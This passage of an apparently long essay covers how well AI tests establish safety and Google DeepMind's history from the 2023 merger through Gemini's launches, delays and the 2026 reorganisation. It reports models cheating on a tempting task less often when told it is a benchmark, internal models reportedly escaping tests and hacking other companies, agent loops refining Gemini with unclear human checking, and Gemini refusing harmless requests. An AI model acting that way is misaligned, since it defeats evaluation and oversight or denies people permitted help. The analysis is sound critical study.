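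A laboratory with tests like these would think its agents were worse than they are, which is the safer mistake. But a result published within days pointed to the opposite error. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

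This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may also conflict less than they seem to. The added line told the model roughly what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the purpose of the test, as the agents did in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments. Either way, we can't take a failure rate from a test and multiply it by a billion unless someone has checked that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

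### How good are the tests?

Even a model that behaves naturally can get a misleading score if the test measures the wrong thing. Researchers have recently started to examine the tests themselves, particularly benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that people use to compare models.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

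Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The rest might report that one model beat another with no test of whether the difference was due to chance, and readers could not do even the simple calculation above for those papers.

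The exact percentages are somewhat imprecise, because pairs of experts who reviewed the same papers, in a sample of 46, agreed only moderately. The study also covers only published research up to 2024, so it doesn't measure how good the companies' private tests are now. But 16.0% is so low that the overall result is poor even with these limitations.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reasoned that two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, and compared the rest. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Benchmarks scored in a similar way tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject.

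One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't know. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning, and models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies releasing a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a company could improve its model's logic and appear to have made it fairer.

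Desai and colleagues warn against concluding from weak agreement between safety tests that researchers build bad tests. Safety may consist of many different properties that don't correlate with one another, in which case we should expect the tests to agree only weakly. A single safety score would then be even less informative.

The organisation Humane Intelligence makes a harsher complaint in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026). It argues that evaluations of every kind often fail at the first step of the scientific method, which is to define what they are testing. This looks too strong for published benchmarks, since many of the papers in *Measuring what Matters* did offer a definition. It is more plausible for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave and may never write down what would count as success.

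Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety requires less evidence for weightier claims, and red teaming is also among their worst cases. Researchers publish the code, the trained model and the test set for an ordinary result in image recognition, but a company claiming that its model gives no serious help with weapons may publish a few sentences and leave out how the testers worked or what threshold they used. This is a position paper and its ratings are partly judgement, but the examples are easy to recognise.

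Safety researchers say much the same among themselves. The research organisation FAR.AI summarised a July meeting of nearly 200 of them in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The problems it listed included tests that run on a fraction of the computing power models use in practice, and benchmarks whose expert graders know less than the models they are grading. Hassabis admitted at Stanford that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of necessary checks, because the science isn't settled. It would be unfair to blame a laboratory for lacking tests that nobody has invented, but it can be frank about how little the existing ones establish, as the second criterion requires.

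### When one error is too many

Science progresses through mistakes, as long as someone can still learn from them. DeepMind could lose at Pong for months and learn from the defeats. Up to a point, a developer can also learn from a chatbot's wrong answers, even 300,000 of them.

The method fails when an error can't be undone. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, its makers could not repair the damage in the next version. Passing many tests is little help either. A failure rate of one in a billion, though excellent for most software, is far too high when the failure is a catastrophe, and ruling out that rate would take three billion realistic trials without a failure, which nobody can run.

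Engineers in other fields assess the risk of a disaster without waiting for one to happen. A nuclear engineer studies how each part can fail, works out what would follow, and adds barriers that hold even if the first calculation was wrong. The equivalent in AI would be to understand why a model can't do something, test it for the separate skills a disaster would require, and set limits that don't depend on its good behaviour. This is the best reason to keep understanding as a separate criterion, even though testing is much easier.

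These precautions have to begin before release, because building a model only to study it is safer than selling it but still risky. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models from the two companies had broken out of internal tests and hacked other companies.

How far this counts against learning by release depends on whether small failures will come before large ones, which nobody knows yet. If dangerous behaviour grows gradually, a developer can release models, watch for trouble and pull back in time, but not if the behaviour appears suddenly in a system that had passed every test. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A developer that relies on small failures as a warning should at least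 decide beforehand which of them would make it stop.

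## Why did Google merge DeepMind with Google Brain, and what did that change?

Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 because ChatGPT had made the company look slow, and because it was paying two groups of researchers to do overlapping work. By then, little still separated DeepMind's research from Google's business. DeepMind's founders had spent about seven years trying to secure that separation through contracts and legal structures, but most of their attempts had failed before ChatGPT existed.

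### What the founders asked for

DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014 because building AGI would take far more money and computing power than a start-up could obtain. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* puts the price at $500 million, and other reports give figures as high as $650 million. The founders also made two demands unusual in the sale of a technology company.

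One term was a ban on military use. According to Hassabis, the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". He described such terms to Wired as early as 2015, according to TechYes. The other was an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Neither company published the agreement, so most of what we know about its terms comes from people who negotiated them.

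By later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, a board member. Later that year, Musk helped found OpenAI, which he saw as a counterweight to Google. Google never published a list of members, and there is no sign that the board ever decided anything. It probably could not have restrained Google, since it had no regular meetings and at least one of its members was about to back a competitor.

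In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. Google also published a set of AI principles that year, after about 4,000 of its employees had signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. The principles listed things Google would not build, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people.

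Meanwhile the founders spent several years negotiating with Google for a stronger safeguard than a board. They wanted DeepMind to have a separate legal structure, similar to those that non-profit organisations use, so that no single company would control AGI if the laboratory built it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks that spring, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

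Google had an obvious reason to refuse. DeepMind reported a loss of about £477 million for 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts the same year. Few companies would keep funding such losses at a laboratory they could no longer direct. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby reports that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. A successful fund might have given the laboratory some income of its own, but DeepMind depended on Google for nearly everything and could not leave without Google's agreement.

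### Trust in place of structure

Hassabis concluded from this defeat that governance structures had been the wrong thing to ask for. He told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. Later he decided to focus on "creating real trust — trust that was actually useful", and on taking part in decisions about safety. The quotations appear in an article by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 (Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Hassabis objected to a governance board because it "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

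Hassabis said this well over a year after the talks had collapsed. His conversations with Mallaby for the book, more than thirty hours in all, began just as ChatGPT appeared, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). People often decide they never really needed something after they fail to get it, but he may still have been right.

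Events at OpenAI soon provided some evidence for his view. In November 2023 its board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board with formal control of a company may not control it in practice if the employees and investors side with someone else. A respected insider can also hear about a problem months before any board does, and often get it fixed without a fight.

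In his longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner replies that an insider faces the same crunch as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. An executive owns shares in the company, is fond of his colleagues, and bases part of his identity on working there. This seems to me the better argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. Outsiders also can't tell whether a seat at the table is working. If Hassabis quietly prevented ten bad decisions, it would look the same to them as if he had prevented none.

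Some arrangements fall between a powerful board and pure trust. In 2026 Turner drafted a 25-page proposal for one to cover Google's government contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-seat review body, with two seats held by the cloud business, which sells these contracts. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days and could not veto it. Google could still break a promise, but if executives overrode the body's advice, a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose it.

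In a 2024 letter described by The Verge Today, some DeepMind employees also asked for a new governance body to keep militaries from using their technology. They argued that military work went against the laboratory's mission and its published AI principles. Two years later, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the laboratory, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust the leadership, but that "it's all left very broad."

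### ChatGPT, the code red and Bard

For years Google could be careful with chatbots because no rival had a popular one. It announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in 2021 and then kept it mostly to itself. Even after ChatGPT appeared, Dean told staff at a December 2022 meeting that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because its reputation would suffer more if a chatbot made things up, CNBC reported.

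OpenAI had also been fairly cautious before ChatGPT started the product race. According to *Book review*, it released ChatGPT in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby writes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

Google quickly changed its rules for releasing AI. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. Pichai later said on the newspaper's podcast Hard Fork that he had not issued one himself, but that others might have used the phrase in emails. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new products for the year, a "green lane" to speed up their fairness reviews, and an effort to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.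 Zuckerberg had made a similar trade-off between speed and risk at Facebook and had described it more bluntly.

Google responded to ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard. Pichai announced it on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In Google's own advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which astronomers had taken with a telescope in Chile in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, and employees complained on an internal message board that the announcement had been rushed and botched. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, as an experiment.

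The Bloomberg reporters Davey Alba and Julia Love published the most detailed account of the objections on 19 April, the day before the merger. They had spoken to 18 current and former employees and seen internal messages. One employee who tested Bard before its launch called it a pathological liar. Another wrote that its advice on scuba diving would probably end in serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. Sources also told the reporters that in March the head of Google's AI governance group overruled members of her own team who had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone, and that senior leaders had chosen to go ahead with a limited experiment. Google said responsible AI was still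 a top priority.

Eighteen people are a small part of a company of Google's size, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The overruled evaluation is harder to discount, because the team responsible for assessing the risk had done so before release, as a scientific approach would require, and Google released the product anyway. Nobody seems to have died from following Bard's diving advice, but the employees could not have known that before the release.

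DeepMind was largely uninvolved in this. Bard ran on LaMDA, which was developed elsewhere in Google. Hassabis's caution had kept DeepMind's own chatbot, Sparrow, private but had done little to slow Google's. An independent DeepMind would have had even less say over Bard, which counts against the view that he should have protected the laboratory's independence at all costs.

### The merger of April 2023

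The two groups had different strengths, though ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind* (2023) lists their achievements together. DeepMind was known for complete systems that each did one remarkable thing, such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and WaveNet, which generated realistic speech. Google Brain was known for components that others could build with. Its researchers helped invent the transformer and developed TensorFlow and JAX, software for building neural networks and training them on large numbers of chips.

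DeepMind and Google Brain were duplicating each other's work on language models. DeepMind had built Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, while Google's other researchers had built LaMDA and PaLM. They were also competing for the same chips. Dean has recalled writing a one-page memo arguing that Google was being stupid to divide its people, ideas and computing power in this way. The Next Web wrote at the time that the two camps "had developed an internal rivalry". So there would have been a decent case for combining them even without a race to build AI.

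Pichai and Hassabis gave their reasons for the merger on 20 April 2023. Pichai wrote that one team with Google's computing resources behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Silicon Republic's *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams* (2023) quotes his promise of "the bold and responsible development of general AI". In a message to his staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis wrote of solving the biggest challenges facing humanity, advancing science, and creating products that would improve billions of lives.

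Hassabis wrote in his message that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of our time, and that to do so "we need to work with greater speed". So he presented speed as necessary for safety. Three months earlier, Time had printed his advice against moving fast and breaking things. The two statements are compatible, since a laboratory could in principle move fast without breaking things. But he did not mention testing systems before release or understanding one step before taking the next, and he did not suggest that anything might have to wait.

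Reporters described the merger as a response to competition. Alba and Love (2023) called it Google's latest move "to keep from falling behind in the AI race", and Silicon UK suggested that it might mean the end of DeepMind as an independent unit. The executives and the press agreed that the purpose was to go faster but gave different reasons. Hassabis did not mention OpenAI, Microsoft or ChatGPT in his message.

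In private, Hassabis sounded much more like the reporters. According to *Book review*, about five months after ChatGPT's release, which would be around the time of the merger, he described the situation to Mallaby as "wartime" and complained that the two rival companies had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". An unguarded remark to a biographer is probably better evidence of motive than a prepared public announcement. I don't think this makes the announcement false, because Hassabis had long wanted to cure diseases with AI and could also want to beat OpenAI.

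The new posts went to people from both groups, but DeepMind's people came out ahead.

| Person | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice president of research at DeepMind | Head of research and of a new scientific board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Leader of Google Brain | Member of the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
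| Eli Collins | Vice president of product at Google Research | Vice president of product at Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Research, which included Google Brain | Google's chief scientist |

Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023) and Daily Research News' *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023) list most of these posts. The leader of Google Brain now reported to a DeepMind executive, who reported to Hassabis. Dean gave up running a large research organisation for a more senior title, and in that role would help lead the technical work on Gemini.

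The scientific board had a different job from the ethics board of 2014. Hassabis wrote that it would oversee the "research progress and direction" of the lab, and he and four colleagues were to choose its members from inside the company. It could help scientists decide what to work on and perhaps catch each other's mistakes, but his description didn't give it power over releases.

Hassabis organised the merged laboratory much as he had organised DeepMind. TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Mallaby describes "strike teams", a method Hassabis had brought from the video game industry, in which researchers leave their own projects and work together on shared code towards a defined result. DeepMind had achieved AlphaFold with this sort of concentrated effort, and the merged laboratory used the same method for Gemini, the model Google needed to catch up with OpenAI. DeepMind was worth putting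 in charge partly because it already knew how to direct scientists towards a goal.

### The product and responsibility teams move in

The merger left a good deal of Google's AI work outside the new laboratory. Pichai moved much of the rest in during 2024.

In April of that year he moved the remaining Google Research teams that built large AI models into Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI teams, which studied problems such as bias and harmful answers. He said this would bring the Responsible AI researchers closer to where the company built and scaled its models. In October he also moved in the Gemini app team, led by Sissie Hsiao. He expected this to improve feedback between the app team and the researchers and to speed up the deployment of new models.

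The October 2024 move probably changed the laboratory more than the merger had. Until then, Google DeepMind made models and other parts of Google turned most of them into products. Now Hassabis was responsible both for deciding whether a model was good enough and for an app that needed new models to keep up with ChatGPT. Someone with both jobs can see the app's failures at once and have the model's makers correct them. But when the two jobs conflict, it helps to have two people argue about it, and after the move much of that argument had to take place within the laboratory or in Hassabis's own mind.

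Moving the Responsible AI teams involved a similar trade-off. Researchers who sit with a model's builders can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate department may see the model only after the launch date is set. But the researchers now had the same boss as the people whose work they were examining. Reporting outside the laboratory seems not to have protected such teams very well either, since Google overruled its risk reviewers on Bard before any of these moves.

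### Did DeepMind lose its independence, or did Hassabis gain control?

Some employees' accounts support the view that the merger ended DeepMind as a research-first laboratory. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Liguori, who joined in 2023, when DeepMind seemed to her "a dream company" with the "aura of being a research-oriented place". By October 2026 she was urging her colleagues to "stay human" and warning them against a race to deploy general-purpose AI. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was absorbing the laboratory and that power was moving from London to California. One of them called the leadership change a "small step" that continued the trend.

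But the merger did not stop scientific research. Liguori's first work at the laboratory was on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, and Google DeepMind published a new version of AlphaFold a year after the merger. DeepMind did lose the freedom to keep its best general system in the laboratory for as long as its scientists liked, as it had done with Sparrow. It had that freedom only because Google was paying and was in no hurry. The failed talks of 2021 had already shown that DeepMind could not keep that freedom against Google's wishes.

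The more hopeful reading, that one of the industry's more cautious leaders got control of Google's AI, also has some merit. For more than three years Hassabis ran the laboratory that made Google's main models. DeepMind's executives held the top research posts, and from 2024 he also oversaw the Responsible AI researchers and the Gemini app. Google had already launched Bard without him, and it would almost certainly have built Gemini under someone else if he had refused the job.

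But Hassabis's control was limited, because Pichai was still his boss and had merged the groups to move faster. If Hassabis had then announced that he would study each step for ten years, he could not have expected to keep his job for long. He could influence how Google built and tested its models, but he never had the power to decide whether Google should be in the race at all. His wartime remark also suggests that he needed little pushing, at least in the spring of 2023.

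I think the first reading describes the laboratory better, though the second is a fair defence of Hassabis. By April 2023, he could no longer choose an independent DeepMind that did careful science at its own pace. He could lead the race from inside Google or watch someone else lead it, and he could reasonably choose to lead. But he was gambling on his personal influence. When he became chair in 2026, his direct authority over the laboratory passed to Kavukcuoglu, and no charter or independent board existed to continue the approach he had once wanted to make binding.

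### The promises about weapons

The promises about weapons are the clearest test of whether trust was enough, because they were specific and Google has now dropped or weakened most of them. In February 2025 Hassabis and Manyika announced new AI principles without the old list of things Google would not build, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis told Perrigo that April, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He explained that the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the world had become more dangerous. A year later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", including classified work, The Information reported (Reuters, 2026, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*). The contract reportedly states that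 the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions (TechYes). Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own (Axios, 2026, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*). Turner had sent his 25-page proposal to Hassabis on 1 April 2026. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment, and Turner resigned after Google signed. Hassabis made his remark about unchanged principles a year before the contract, though it is sometimes quoted as an answer to Turner. Turner's objection is that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and also left the principles unchanged. Hassabis could reply that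 the weighing of benefits was the principle and the prohibitions only applied it, but the 2014 condition was a flat ban. Google still turns away some military work, and it reportedly withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Such a review depends on knowing what the customer intends to do, and as Turner points out, Google will often have no way of knowing how a military uses Gemini on a classified network.

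## What happened once the merged laboratory had to compete with ChatGPT?

Google launched Gemini 1.0, the merged laboratory's first answer to ChatGPT, on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. In the preceding weeks, The Information reported that Google had quietly postponed Gemini's debut until January and cancelled in-person events, apparently because the model was unreliable in some languages other than English. Google then scheduled an online preview for early December after all, which could ease some of the pressure from investors who wanted proof that it could catch up with OpenAI.

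The launch was more careful than this suggests. Gemini came in three sizes, and Google put the middle one straight into its chatbot, Bard. It held back Ultra, the largest and most capable, for another two months while it finished safety checks, which included having outsiders try to make the model misbehave. Releasing a weaker model first and testing the stronger one for longer is roughly what someone following a scientific approach would do.

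### Three years of releases

The table lists the main Gemini models since then, with the date when developers or the public could first use each one, often as a preview.

| Model | Release | Months since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 8 |
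| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 8 |

Google has started a new generation of Gemini about once a year throughout the race, with an upgrade two or three months into each. The intervals haven't shrunk, though we might expect competition to shorten them.

The year between generations doesn't give scientists a full year to study each model, though. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), Google said in July 2026 that it had already begun the "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Google had not yet released its previous large model, which it was still testing with partners. The upgrades also come too quickly for most outside scientists, who could easily spend three months designing a study of a model and then find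 that Google had replaced it.

The table leaves out most of the Flash models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper. Google released four of these in 106 days in the summer of 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). The last two each came about three weeks after the previous one.

### Three launches that went wrong

On the day Google launched Gemini, it published a six-minute video in which a person draws a duck, plays games and makes hand gestures while Gemini comments aloud, apparently in real time. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that its staff had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed their questions. In one scene, a hand makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors without help. In the actual test, staff showed the model pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing, and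 hinted that it was a game.

Google had disclosed some of this. It acknowledged in a note under the video that it had shortened the delays and answers, and it published the real prompts in a separate post for developers. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and answers were real and that the team had made the video to inspire developers. When Hassabis presented a similar assistant the following May, Google took care to state that it had filmed the demonstration in real time.

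The video harmed nobody, but it was perhaps the least scientific of Google's mistakes in this period, because it misrepresented an experiment. A headline comparison at the launch had a similar weakness. Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Ultra on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Ultra's score drew on 32 attempts at reasoning through each question, while GPT-4 answered after seeing five examples. When both models were given five examples, GPT-4 won by 86.4% to 83.7%. When both used the more elaborate method, Ultra won by 90.0% to 87.3%. Google's scientists had done their job by including all of these numbers in the technical report, and the company chose among them for its advertising.

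The next failure, in February 2024, involved Gemini's pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and Gemini also varied the race of the American founding fathers. On 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended, refusing some harmless requests.

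Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Hassabis told a conference in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks. It took six months, and paying customers got it first. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on AI, gave the most direct diagnosis, blaming "mostly" a lack of thorough testing. That seems right, since a few dozen historical requests would have exposed the problem in an afternoon. The fault lay in a measure Google had added to prevent bias, and Google needed to check what that measure did, however good its intentions. Still, Google did stop when it found the fault, and six months is a long time to go without a popular feature while competing with other AI companies.

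Haste is a less likely explanation for the mistakes in AI Overviews, the summaries that an AI model writes above Google's ordinary search results. Before showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, Google had tried them for about a year on volunteers, who had used them billions of times, and had run red-teaming exercises and tests on typical searches. Within days of the launch, people were sharing summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an old Reddit joke, and eating at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

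Liz Reid, the head of search, replied that many of the screenshots were fake but acknowledged that some odd and inaccurate answers had appeared. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. Reid wrote that there was nothing quite like having millions of people use the feature with many novel searches. She also said Google had found a content policy breach in fewer than one in seven million distinct searches that produced a summary. That is a good rate, but a summary can be wrong without breaching a content policy.

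AI Overviews are probably the best evidence for Hassabis's view that the public finds faults a company's own tests miss. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat until the question became a joke. But Google expanded the feature from volunteers to a whole country in about a week. It could have found the same faults while exposing fewer people to them by opening the feature to one state or to one kind of question.

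Hassabis bears only limited responsibility for these failures. His laboratory supplied the models, but other parts of Google ran the Gemini app until October 2024, and AI Overviews belonged to the search division.

### Brin's memo and the success of Gemini 3

In February 2025 Brin sent the staff working on Gemini a memo, which The New York Times obtained. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He wrote that competition had accelerated immensely and that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He wanted staff to use Google's own AI to write code, because he thought AI improving itself would lead to AGI. The Verge published more of the memo, in which Brin complained that Google's products were overrun with filters and that the company couldn't keep building "nanny products".

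Some of Brin's memo was fair. Raghavan had admitted a year earlier that Gemini refused harmless requests, and blocking innocent questions makes nobody safer. But the memo left little room for Hassabis's plan to do the most rigorous work in the last stages before AGI, because Brin was telling many of the people who would do that work that the last stage had arrived and that they should hurry. The memo did not change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office. A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), though there is no evidence that the memo was the reason.

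Long hours became normal for at least some of the staff. An engineer interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) had been "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time" because of the feeling of having to catch up. The engineer thought constant crunch time usually works badly and burns people out. Tired people are also poor critics of their own work, which matters in a laboratory that relies on its staff to notice when something is wrong.

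For a while the effort worked. Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, beat its rivals on most standard tests, and Google built it into Search on the first day. The Gemini app was also growing quickly. A new image editor, Nano Banana, had brought it 13 million first-time users in four days that September.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI. He postponed work on advertising and several other projects so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it.

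In 2017 Hassabis had worried about a race in which developers cut corners. Here his own laboratory's success gave a rival a reason to hurry. Releasing a good model was enough to cause this, without anyone at Google having to be reckless.

### The flagship that didn't arrive

At Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next large model, would come out in June, but it did not. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had moved the target to July to collect more feedback from early testers, especially on real business uses.

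By mid-July, Bloomberg was reporting that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro to improve the model, particularly its coding. Google had changed the training data in late June, but the results were disappointing, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026). The company's structure also made the work harder. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* describes overlapping coding projects at DeepMind, the cloud business, Android and the consumer product teams. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the news, Outlook Business reported.

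An engineer told Nolan that Google began neglecting coding in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile its rivals were building agents that could write software, and these turned out to be useful for much other office work. A DeepMind employee gave the same explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). On this account, Google competed badly because it copied the rival it feared most and missed where the field was going, although Brin had told staff months earlier how much coding mattered. By April 2026 he and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved in a strike team on coding, and Brin was urging DeepMind in a new memo to turn its models into "primary developers" of code.

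In early September Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". Its best available model ranked tenth on an index of overall performance compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, was asking "gemini who?" on X. Google's next flagship was Gemini 4.

### Was Google being careful?

From the outside, a laboratory that misses its deadlines while it tests a model with partners looks much like one that follows Hassabis's advice. Google said it would launch 3.5 Pro "as soon as it's ready". According to The Wall Street Journal, it discarded several candidates because they did not improve enough on the smaller Flash models. Google could have ended the embarrassment by releasing one of them as 3.5 Pro. It took some discipline to hold back while investors were watching and competitors were jeering.

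But the evidence suggests that the delay was mainly due to technical difficulty. The detailed accounts are about coding, and the discarded candidates fell short on performance. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company had to improve in coding and agents. No one at Google appears to have said publicly that the model failed a safety test or did something its makers could not explain. Google would have had good reason to mention such a finding, since stopping because of a danger is a much more flattering explanation than trailing rivals in coding. Hassabis also published his essay on safety standards in the same month as the second missed deadline, and an example from his own laboratory would have helped his case.

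The reporters' sources were mostly people frustrated at falling behind, who may have known more about coding scores than about safety reviews. A safety concern could have played some part without their knowing. Even so, the simplest explanation is that Google wanted a better model and had trouble making one.

Google's actions in the meantime also fit badly with a cautious pause. It released Flash models faster than ever. When it announced Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, it said that long-running loops of AI agents had accelerated the work, and that these loops "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Google had described such a loop in May for two agents that built and played a game, and in August for training a robotics model, but now the agents were refining Gemini itself. Shunyu Yao, a Google DeepMind researcher, called the model "one giant leap for RSI", meaning recursive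 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Shao notes that safety researchers fear this process because it could outpace human oversight. Google hasn't made clear how much of the work people still checked, and Flash models are small, so the immediate risk may have been low. Small models also take few resources to modify, which let several research teams test different ideas in parallel. Running more experiments is good scientific practice, but if machines propose the changes, test them and keep the ones that score well, a model can improve without anyone learning why. This is far from understanding each step before taking the next, unless people stop to study the results, and three weeks between releases leaves little time for that.

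### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

During the delay, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post and handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Gemini's development, research on frontier models, and the app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and did not receive the title of chief executive. On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Vinyals, by then a co-lead of Gemini, went with him.

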